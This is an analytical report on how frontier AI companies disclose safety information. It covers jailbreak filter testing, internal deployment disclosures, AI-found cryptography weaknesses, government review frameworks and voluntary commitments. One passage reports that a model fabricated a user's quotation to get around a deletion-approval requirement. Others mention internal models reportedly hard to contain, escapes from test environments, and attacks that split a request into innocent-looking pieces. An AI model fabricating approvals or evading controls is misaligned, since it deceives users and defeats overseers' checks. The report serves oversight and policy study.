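An honest statement might read like this:

> Our testers made 200 attempts to obtain this kind of help, chosen at random from the types of attempt we see in real use, and none succeeded. At 95% confidence, the filter fails in no more than 1.5% of such attempts. We expect about a million a year, so up to 15,000 could succeed. We do not know how many of those would give someone enough help to cause serious harm. This result does not apply to skilled attackers, whom we tested separately. Our chief safety officer accepted the risk on 3 May and will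 review it after any confirmed failure.

Skilled attackers need a separate test because the calculation assumes that attempts are independent and representative. Attackers' attempts are not independent, because they change their approach after each refusal, and they are not representative, because attackers look for the weakest point and keep using it. After one person finds a method that works and shares it, the failure rate for everyone who copies it could be close to 100%.

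Gray Swan's first test of Fable 5.1 shows how an average can mislead. With Anthropic's extra detectors switched on, 2.05% of attack attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have produced at least one success in about 39 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in only 18, with an average success rate of about 4.6% in those scenarios. An attacker who worked out which scenarios were weak would succeed much more often than the overall average suggests.

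The formula is just as unreliable for large tests by a single team. The testing firm 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts to Fable 5.1 without getting anything an attacker could use as a weapon, which would give an upper bound of about 0.045%. But many of those prompts probably resembled one another, and a different team might think of something 10a Labs did not. A count of failures on individual requests would also miss Trajectory Labs' method of asking for innocent-looking pieces. When skilled attackers test a model, the company should report how long the best of them worked, what they knew about the safeguards and what they achieved.

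### Models that stay inside the company

Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, so the card can miss much of what happens when they use a model internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a list of disclosures to fill this gap. The list covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, safety testing or producing training data, even if the public can use it too. This scope is sensible because a released model with access to the company's training code could do as much damage there as an unreleased one.

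The list has four categories, each with its own benefits and risks.

| Category | What the company discloses | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, their benchmark scores and their share of the computing power used to run models | Outsiders can spot sudden jumps and judge how fast AI research is speeding up | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may race to catch up |
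| Usage | The models' tasks, how long they work without human direction and how much of their work experts review | Outsiders can judge how far an error or sabotage could spread | Rivals learn working methods, and weak oversight may attract criticism |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls, attempts to defeat them and results of misalignment tests | Outsiders can find weaknesses and judge whether the controls suit the risk | Attackers, or a misaligned model, could learn how to evade the controls |
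| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, responses to worrying behaviour and how often the rules change | Outsiders can assess the danger from insiders and whether staff can raise concerns | The company may avoid examining itself closely, or point to a rival's weaker rules |

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted reviewers. As an example of the benefits, they cite a METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who knew nothing about the systems could hardly have found them.

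Confidentiality does less to keep companies from avoiding self-examination. A company that fears what it might have to report can decide not to investigate, and it may fear a regulator more than the public. Racing is also hard to prevent, because rivals can learn from even a broad summary that a company is ahead. These are reasons to limit the detail, but rivals can often guess that a leading laboratory has something better in development.

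For companies unwilling to disclose everything, the paper recommends starting with four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safety measures apply to them?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

A company would answer these questions whenever its internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. Charnock and colleagues prefer a regular report to a section in the system card, because a section tied to one release may leave out work that did not contribute to that release.

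### The November 2026 reports

On 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control of it was widening dangerously fast. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can...* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the claims that both companies have internal models far more capable than anything they have released, and that the most advanced have become difficult, and in some cases impossible, to contain or control even during testing. These are serious claims that outsiders cannot check. The companies could confirm or correct them by disclosing information in the four categories.

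Anthropic had already disclosed some capabilities of an internal model, called Model 2, in its August risk report, and said it had no plans to release the model. In one of the company's tests, models try to find the causes of real engineering problems that its staff have solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%. The scores suggest that Model 2 was well ahead of Mythos 5 on this work but not close to replacing the staff. thezvi notes that the company might have held Model 2 back because it was too dangerous or because it was specialised for internal tasks. It is unclear whether Model 2 is one of the models that worried employees in November.

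How a company uses a model matters more as the model gets harder to control. A model that answers researchers' questions in an isolated system can do limited harm, but one that writes code to train its successor could pass on a fault that nobody notices for months. The companies could say which of these the November models do, and how much of the code an expert reads, without revealing how the models work.

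The claim that some models are impossible to contain concerns safety mitigations, and existing disclosures offer a partial example of how to report on these. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed several kinds of internal monitoring, including automatic checks on the use of its coding tool and on proposed changes to code. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported what such monitoring had caught. In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, so it made up a quotation from the user. Workarounds of this kind occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, but without the total number of responses, a reader cannot tell whether that means ten cases or ten thousand. For the November models, a company should report how many times a model got out of its test environment, what it reached and how long staff took to notice.

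Governance disclosures would show who decides what a company does with its future models. Faisal reports that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models. Neither company had announced a choice. Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so if they kept models internal, the public would need another regular source of information about who may use them and who can shut them down.

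Anthropic's report of 14 August covered events up to 15 July. Under the 90-day rule, the next report would have been due by 12 November, twelve days before the employees' concerns became public. If a model had escaped its controls before then, the company should have reported sooner, because such a failure is a significant change.

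## What should be public, and what should only a government see?

A disclosure detailed enough to satisfy a sceptical reader can also help a rival, a thief or someone planning an attack, so companies have good reasons to keep some details from the public. These reasons seldom justify withholding a whole document, and they are weaker when the details would go only to a government institute that can keep them secret. Governments withhold information too, and the United States has published very little about how it reviews new models.

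### Reasons for withholding, and the replies

Publishing some details would help attackers. If testers find a series of prompts that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, anyone who reads the prompts may be able to get the same explanation. But readers can judge the safeguard without seeing the prompts. For example, a customer can learn a good deal about Fable 5.1's filter from Anthropic's summary of Trajectory Labs' attacks, which leaves the prompts out.

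When a company can fix a flaw, it can publish the details afterwards. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent before describing them, so the description was of little use to attackers. Delay is harder to manage when a method gets past the safeguards of many companies' models, because no single company can fix the problem. In that case, the company that finds the method should warn the others privately before publishing.

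Companies also want to protect trade secrets. They can give an institute the full text and the public a redacted one, and they can often replace a secret figure with a range. For example, a company could report that a new model took two to three times as much computing power as the last one without giving either amount. Readers of a redacted text can't tell whether the company blacked out a trade secret or an embarrassing fact, so someone outside the company needs to see the full version.

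Security is another reason to keep some information from the public. Details of where a company stores a model's weights, which employees can access them and what its monitoring system detects could help a thief. Customers and the public mostly need to know what kind of attacker the defences could stop, and whether an outsider has tested them by trying to break them. Sharing with governments also carries a security risk, because an institute that holds a copy of a model or a confidential report becomes another target for thieves.

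Tests can also lose their value when people know what is in them. A model may have seen a published test's questions and answers during training, so a high score may only show that it memorized them. A developer who knows the questions on a test for dangerous abilities could train a model to do badly on them while leaving those abilities intact. Testers can publish their method, the scores and a few sample questions, then release the rest when they retire the test. Until then, an independent expert should check the hidden questions for mistakes.

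### What companies may redact

California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice both let companies remove sensitive material from what they publish, but treat the full text very differently.

| | California, SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the full text | Nobody automatically; the company must keep what it removed for five years | The AI Office, except where national security law requires redactions |
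| What the public receives | The safety framework and the report on each model, with redactions | Summaries of both, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What the company may remove | Whatever it needs to remove to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to obey the law | Material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
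| Whether it must explain | Yes, as far as it can without giving away the secret | No |

In California, readers can see that something is missing and roughly why, but no official has the complete document unless the state asks for it. In Europe, the AI Office has the complete document, but readers may not know what the company left out of the summary. The two approaches would work well together, with companies sending the full text to a regulator and explaining each removal to the public.

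A company's explanation for withholding information needs to be specific enough for critics to challenge. If a company says it withheld "monthly figures for the share of our research that AI does, because rivals could infer our plans", critics know what kind of evidence is missing and can argue that a yearly figure would have been safe to publish. They can do neither if the company says only that the information is "commercially sensitive".

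In California, only the Attorney General can challenge a redaction in court, by arguing that it was unnecessary and that the company therefore failed to publish what the law requires. Members of the public can complain to the Attorney General but cannot sue. In Illinois, outside auditors will start reading the unredacted documents in 2028, which should make unjustified redactions easier to find.

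The AI Office can compare a company's public summary with the full report and question what is missing. It probably cannot require a fuller summary, because the duty to publish comes from the code, and the Commission cannot fine a company solely for departing from the code. People in the EU can also ask the Commission for documents under its general public access rules, and challenge a refusal through the European Ombudsman or the EU's General Court. Such a request would probably fail for most of a model report, because those rules protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure, and the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets.

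### The unpublished American framework

The US government finished the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 in August but has refused to publish it, even after a lawsuit.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued about a month later. In September the government gave it 132 pages of records. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found on the group's narrowed request. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review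 Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal, which came despite a September agreement with the group.

The government cited three exemptions for the framework, covering classified information, information protected by another statute, and internal deliberations or legal advice. The first is surprising, because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. When the White House announced in August that the framework was complete, an official defended keeping it private by saying the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). That suggests at least part of the framework was unclassified at the time. The exemption for deliberations is also an awkward fit for a finished document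 that officials had already gone through with companies.

Some of the contents have leaked. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing people briefed on the meetings, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the government's review, the models would stay in high-security environments with limited access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. If companies follow that advice, the government will learn little about models in early development, even though the order lets developers ask about those too.

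None of these leaked terms would help anyone attack a computer, but a company that wasn't invited to the officials' briefings needs them to work out whether its next model might qualify. Gold reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, while smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of the discussions.

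Gold was reporting on a letter to President Trump from 28 organisations, including the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, in which the organisations accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework for confidentiality or national security. They asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details, and argued that Congress needed them to write good legislation. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' position.

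In an August letter, a group of US senators similarly asked for an unclassified account of the administration's policy within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Governments routinely divide documents this way, and the same division would suit the framework. The public part could explain who may take part, what they must hand over, how the government protects it and how a company can object to a decision. Anything that would reveal the test could go in the annex.

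### The classified benchmark

The case for keeping the benchmark itself secret is much stronger. A realistic hacking test may include flaws that also exist in systems in use, and the choice of tasks could show foreign intelligence services which attacks worry the United States most. The threshold is also classified. A company that knew it could adjust a model to score just below it and avoid a review. Under the order, officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model qualifies without learning by how much.

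Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside validation. This slightly overstates the NSA's role, because it develops the benchmark with two other agencies, but its director does make the final decision on each model. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, no independent expert would be able to notice.

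The Federation proposes that the Department of Defense appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that the extra review would take time and money but considers this manageable.

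This is a sensible way to check a secret test, though the assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which pays for the centres. The assessors would be well placed to catch a technical error but might hesitate to tell their main customer that it was using its powers too widely.

The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models. There is little reason to keep the criteria secret. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning, for example, that a water company qualifies if it serves more than a certain number of homes. Publishing that rule would also let a company that was turned down check whether officials had applied it fairly.

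### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

Cryptography protects bank logins, private messages and payments with mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve. Someone who found a much faster way to solve them could read protected data or forge digital signatures. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems, chosen to resist future quantum computers.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described better attacks on HAWK, a new signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication put nobody at immediate risk. On 30 November the company published theoretical results about lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods. It had first shown them to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*,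 2026).

The companies had also made discoveries about cryptography that people rely on today, but did not publish them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. These discussions had been under way since the summer.

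The public first heard about the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA and two other agencies announced in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed findings affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), the NSA's own notice the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the encryption that protects sensitive information, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

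Both descriptions may be right. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A weakness that takes ten years to exploit doesn't threaten a card payment made today, but it seriously threatens military information that must stay secret for thirty years. The agencies could have explained this without revealing anything about the discoveries.

They also did not make clear which systems were affected. In its guidance, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance did not say anyone had broken those methods, but a hurried reader could easily have thought it did. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence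 AI had cracked modern encryption but still thought businesses should move quickly to new algorithms.

Accounts differ on what the government asked the companies to do. On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and adds that it is unclear whether every company agreed. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on such reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Two news organisations reported a request, so the NSA probably did ask for something, but the exact terms are unknown.

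Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models, and that they had promptly reported these to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They also said the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They announced no pause and described this kind of testing as best practice.

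Withholding the methods is clearly justified, since publishing them could help attackers before anyone had replaced the affected systems. But the delay will be long. OpenAI could patch ChatGPT Agent in a day, but no patch can fix a weakness in the underlying mathematics, so organisations have to replace the cryptography throughout their systems. The two companies plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. Federal agencies have until 2035 under a presidential order from June, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. The companies did not say when, if ever, they would publish the methods.

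Whether to name the algorithms publicly is harder to decide. Naming them would help a hospital that cannot replace everything at once decide where to start. But it would also show a foreign laboratory with a capable model where to look, and the laboratory might need little more than that. The agencies could tell operators of critical systems in confidence, but thousands of organisations would then know the names, so they would not stay secret for long.

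The companies could do more to let others check their claim that there is no immediate threat. Outside cryptographers reviewed the lattice results, but the companies did not mention any such review of these findings. A few independent experts could examine the work in confidence and say publicly whether they agree with the claim. The US government is also the only one the companies mentioned reporting to, although banks and hospitals in other countries use much of the same cryptography.

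Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the research should continue. She considers careful disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use and defenders need time, but she distinguishes caution about publishing from slowing the research itself. Cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, she argues, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on it.

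Her argument is strongest if other laboratories could soon make the same discoveries on their own, because a pause in the United States would then mostly delay defenders. It is weaker if rivals are well behind and would learn most by stealing the results, because a pause would leave them less to steal. VandeHei reports that such theft is one fear among intelligence officials. Better security at the companies would reduce that risk without stopping the work, and Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened theirs.

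The NSA is an unusual recipient for such a report because it both breaks and protects codes, so it may be tempted to keep a weakness secret and use it. According to VandeHei, in this case it instead urged organisations to move to stronger methods, sooner than the companies had expected.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the government and the companies handled the encryption findings. Without seeing the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether these interventions were part of the voluntary review or whether a company could have refused. The government could publish the framework's rules without revealing any encryption weaknesses.

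## Have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

Companies have kept some of their voluntary commitments. The leading developers have published safety frameworks and, for most of their major models, reports on safety tests. But some of those reports came weeks late, at least two companies that promised a framework still had none in mid-2026, and several others have weakened promises they had published. Outsiders know least about what companies tell governments in private, because nobody has to publish it.

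### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check on the 2023 pledges. It scores the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. A company got a point only if it had itself published evidence by the end of 2024.

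Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%. That is low for yes-or-no questions, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the pledges. The whole team settled the remaining answers. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small gaps between companies mean very little.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Part of that gap is probably because the pledges don't suit some signatories. For example, a company that mostly builds products on other firms' models has few model weights of its own to protect.

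Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it describes.) A careful company may prefer not to describe its defences, so a zero doesn't show that its security is poor. The low average for third-party reporting, 34%, is harder to excuse, because companies had promised bounties or similar rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and an unpublicised bounty won't attract many reports.

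Results were most uneven on the second commitment, sharing information. All sixteen companies got credit for joining a forum because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Seven got credit for belonging to a forum that actually shares information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with a government, based on their 2024 agreements with the US institute. The researchers therefore counted permission to test a model as sharing, without evidence of what information was shared. Google got no credit for sharing with a government, although it says it was already working with UK AISI.

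Public reporting was the only one of the eight commitments in which companies promised to publish anything, so most of these zeros are not broken promises. Companies did better on public reporting. Every company reported what its main model could do, which also helps market the model, and all but Apple listed uses they considered inappropriate.

The audit also can't show whether the pledges changed the companies' behaviour, because the companies might have done the same things anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories of any future pledge publish a report six months later on what they did to meet it. The report would take a company little effort and would separate new work from work already under way.

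### Twelve safety frameworks

At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, which studies risk management at AI companies, assessed the twelve existing frameworks. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs this process.

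The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, just ahead of OpenAI on 33%, and the median was 18%. They measure how much the frameworks promise, so a median of 18% doesn't mean that companies kept 18% of their promises. The scores look very low partly because the benchmark comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. A more useful comparison is with a framework that combined the best existing provision on every criterion, which would score 54%. By copying one another, companies could therefore promise about three times as much as the typical framework does now.

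One criterion concerns sharing information with other companies and governments. G42 and Anthropic scored 90% on it, Amazon 75% and Google DeepMind 50%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less, including OpenAI at 10%.

The companies that scored high said whom they would inform and when. Anthropic committed to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than those of the company's second-lowest safety level. G42 promised the government of the United Arab Emirates more detail than it would publish. OpenAI, which scored low, mentioned working with governments and industry bodies but didn't specify what it would share. Most of the other low scorers wrote that they "may" or "aim to" do something, or mentioned outsiders only as possible advisers.

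Two qualifications apply to the 90% scores. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

All twelve companies scored zero on a related criterion, a promise to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, so an evaluator who finds something embarrassing has no published commitment to cite.

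Stelling and colleagues name six signatories with no framework to assess: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai. Mistral and Z.ai still had none in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. These are the clearest broken promises in the record, because the commitment required a specific document by a specific date and anyone can check online whether the document exists.

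### Two broader indexes

The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they publish about their main model. It isn't tied to any pledge. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use the models after release.

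The fall is probably real but smaller than it looks. The 2025 edition was the first to include Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI and the first to change the original questions, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out. Meta's drop from 60 to 31 can't be due to the new entrants, though the changed questions might account for some of it.

The thirteen companies in Stanford University's (2025) index fell into three groups, scoring around 75, 35 and 15. IBM came first, although it does not build the most capable models and scored only 53% in the White House audit. The index covers topics such as training data and economic impact as well as risk, so a company can score well while publishing little about dangerous capabilities.

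The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) assesses safety more directly. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded the companies on that evidence. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

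For information sharing alone, the grades were generally higher: B+ for Anthropic, B- for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and D+ or lower for everyone else. But the ten indicators in this area go beyond disclosure and include a company's stance on AI legislation, whether it answered the institute's questionnaire, and whether its people signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could report its test results scrupulously and still lose marks for disagreeing with the letter. The institute isn't neutral, since it also campaigns for binding rules, but the experts who set the grades are independent of it.

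In response to the index's questionnaire, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any external body. This presumably refers to the company's own policies, because California law requires it to report critical safety incidents. Google DeepMind makes a slightly firmer commitment in its framework. It "aims" to inform governments if a model reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds and poses a serious risk to public safety that the company has not reduced. The institute found no such commitment from xAI or Mistral.

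OpenAI also disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model for dangerous behaviour only "after some period of broad internal use" by its own staff. It may well still have met its promise to test before release.

### What the scores measure

| Company | White House audit | Framework evaluation | Safety index, overall | Safety index, information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ | B+ |
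| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C | B- |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C | B- |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | F | D |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | No framework | F | D- |

Anthropic and OpenAI rank near the top in all three assessments, which is decent evidence that they disclose more than most of their rivals. But scores from different assessments aren't comparable. OpenAI's 83% is the share of pledged actions for which it had published some evidence, while its 33% measures its written policy against an ideal one.

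All of these exercises rest mainly on what companies choose to publish, so a company that shares a great deal in private can score badly. For example, OpenAI scored 10% for its written promises on sharing, yet it gave UK AISI extensive access to GPT-6 Astra for testing. The low score is still informative because OpenAI could stop cooperating at any time without violating its framework.

A company can also score well for a commitment it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value, so they gave xAI 75%, the joint highest score, on a criterion about publishing risk assessments. They report in the same paper that xAI committed to sharing its evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a report on the model.

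The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. A company that tested carelessly but reported confidently could therefore earn a good grade, so index scores are poor evidence that a company is safe. They are best for spotting obvious omissions and for following one company over several years.

### System cards that came late or not at all

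Three well-known cases date from 2025, each with a different excuse or none.

In 2023 Google promised the White House a report on every significant new model it released. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model yet, but it didn't publish the model card (Google's name for a short system card) until about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and the card would come when the model was generally available. The pledge has no exception for experimental releases, and members of the public were already using the model and exposed to any risks it posed.

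OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and chose not to publish a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. This is a better defence than Google's, because the 2023 reporting commitment covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier, and OpenAI already had stronger models. But this defence lets the company decide which of its models are worth reporting on. A model below the frontier can still give harmful advice, and businesses were building products on GPT-4.1.

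The worst case is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and advertised as the most capable model in the world. xAI had not signed the White House pledges, but it had signed the Seoul commitments, and its framework, then a draft, promised to share evaluation results. xAI published a model card in August, about six weeks after the launch. Until then, customers and governments had no official account of how the company had tested the model.

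A delay of a few weeks matters because reporters and researchers examine a model most closely in the days after its launch, when customers are also deciding whether to adopt it. If a report published a month later describes a serious weakness, people have already built the model into their products. A late report also can't show that the company finished its tests before the release. Google and xAI may have done so, but a report published on launch day would have been much better evidence.

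### Commitments that companies rewrote

A company that no longer wants to keep a promise can often change it. Companies own the frameworks they wrote, so revising one breaks no rule. Some revisions are improvements, since a threshold that made sense in 2023 may be useless for the models of 2026. But a reader who sees only the latest version can't tell that the company once promised more.

xAI's framework changed most where it concerned disclosure. In the draft of February 2025, the company committed to have outside experts test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. In the final version, six months later, it wrote that it "may" notify them. The promise of outside testing disappeared, and xAI said only that it might show vetted outsiders or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications.

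xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, according to an analysis that Stelling and colleagues cite. xAI could fairly reply that a draft is not a promise, but it gave no clear reason for the change, and the timing raises the suspicion that it removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

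When Google DeepMind revised its framework in 2025, it retained its conditional promise to inform governments but made the conditions harder to check. The earlier version set one threshold at AI research speeding up to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 pace. The new one refers to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Nobody outside the company knows how much acceleration would cross this threshold, so a statement that a model is below it is less informative to the public than before. Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils that oversaw these decisions with a reference to the "appropriate governance function", so readers no longer know who makes the decisions.

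The best-known revisions concern companies' commitments to stop on their own if a model became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these commitments. In several cases, the new text lets a company consider what its competitors are doing. Anthropic's change drew the most criticism. The company had promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone.

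Anthropic explained its reasons at length, and Stelling and colleagues cite this as an example of how to revise a framework openly. Its 2026 risk reports show that it did not cut back on disclosure when it weakened its pause commitment. Still, disclosure is less useful without a commitment to act on it. When a company had promised to stop at a certain point, readers could compare its test results with that point and ask why it was continuing. Without that promise, the company can now report the same results and answer that its rivals are continuing too.

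These revisions are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which the same four companies signed. The signatories promised to stay below their risk thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. A company can't amend this joint pledge by itself, as it can its own framework. Nobody has tried to hold a company to the stricter Seoul promise, and because each company sets its own thresholds, it can usually avoid the conflict by raising them.

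Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. That seems right about companies' promises to stop, but the evidence on disclosure is more mixed.

### What has improved

More companies now have a framework, and the leading companies' frameworks are now more detailed. Twelve companies published or updated theirs in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. In its latest version, Meta newly promises to publish a description of how it intends each frontier model to behave, to update its report on a model that is involved in a major incident, and to give authorities summaries of the risks from internal use "as appropriate". By June 2026 it had not published any of these descriptions. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish theirs, and OpenAI's is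 about 28,000 words long.

Companies have also begun to share more with one another. In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to break into them, and newly dangerous capabilities. The agreement is much more definite than the 2023 pledge to "work toward" sharing. In February 2026 the forum said that its members had shared such information, but it did not say which members had done so, how much they had shared, or what kinds of incident were involved.

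The public gets more information about misuse than it did in 2023. Between February 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI published nine reports on how it had disrupted hackers, propagandists and other malicious users. Anthropic publishes similar reports. This kind of disclosure is fairly easy for companies because it usually concerns wrongdoing by others.

Companies also disclose more when researchers ask them to, though they can stop answering. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) reports that when the Stanford team invited each developer to submit a report for its 2024 index, the developers disclosed new information on an average of 16 indicators each. Much of what they had withheld was evidently not very secret. For the 2025 edition, seven of the thirteen companies submitted their own reports and the researchers prepared the other six, including those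 for Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. In 2026 xAI failed to answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire for the first time.

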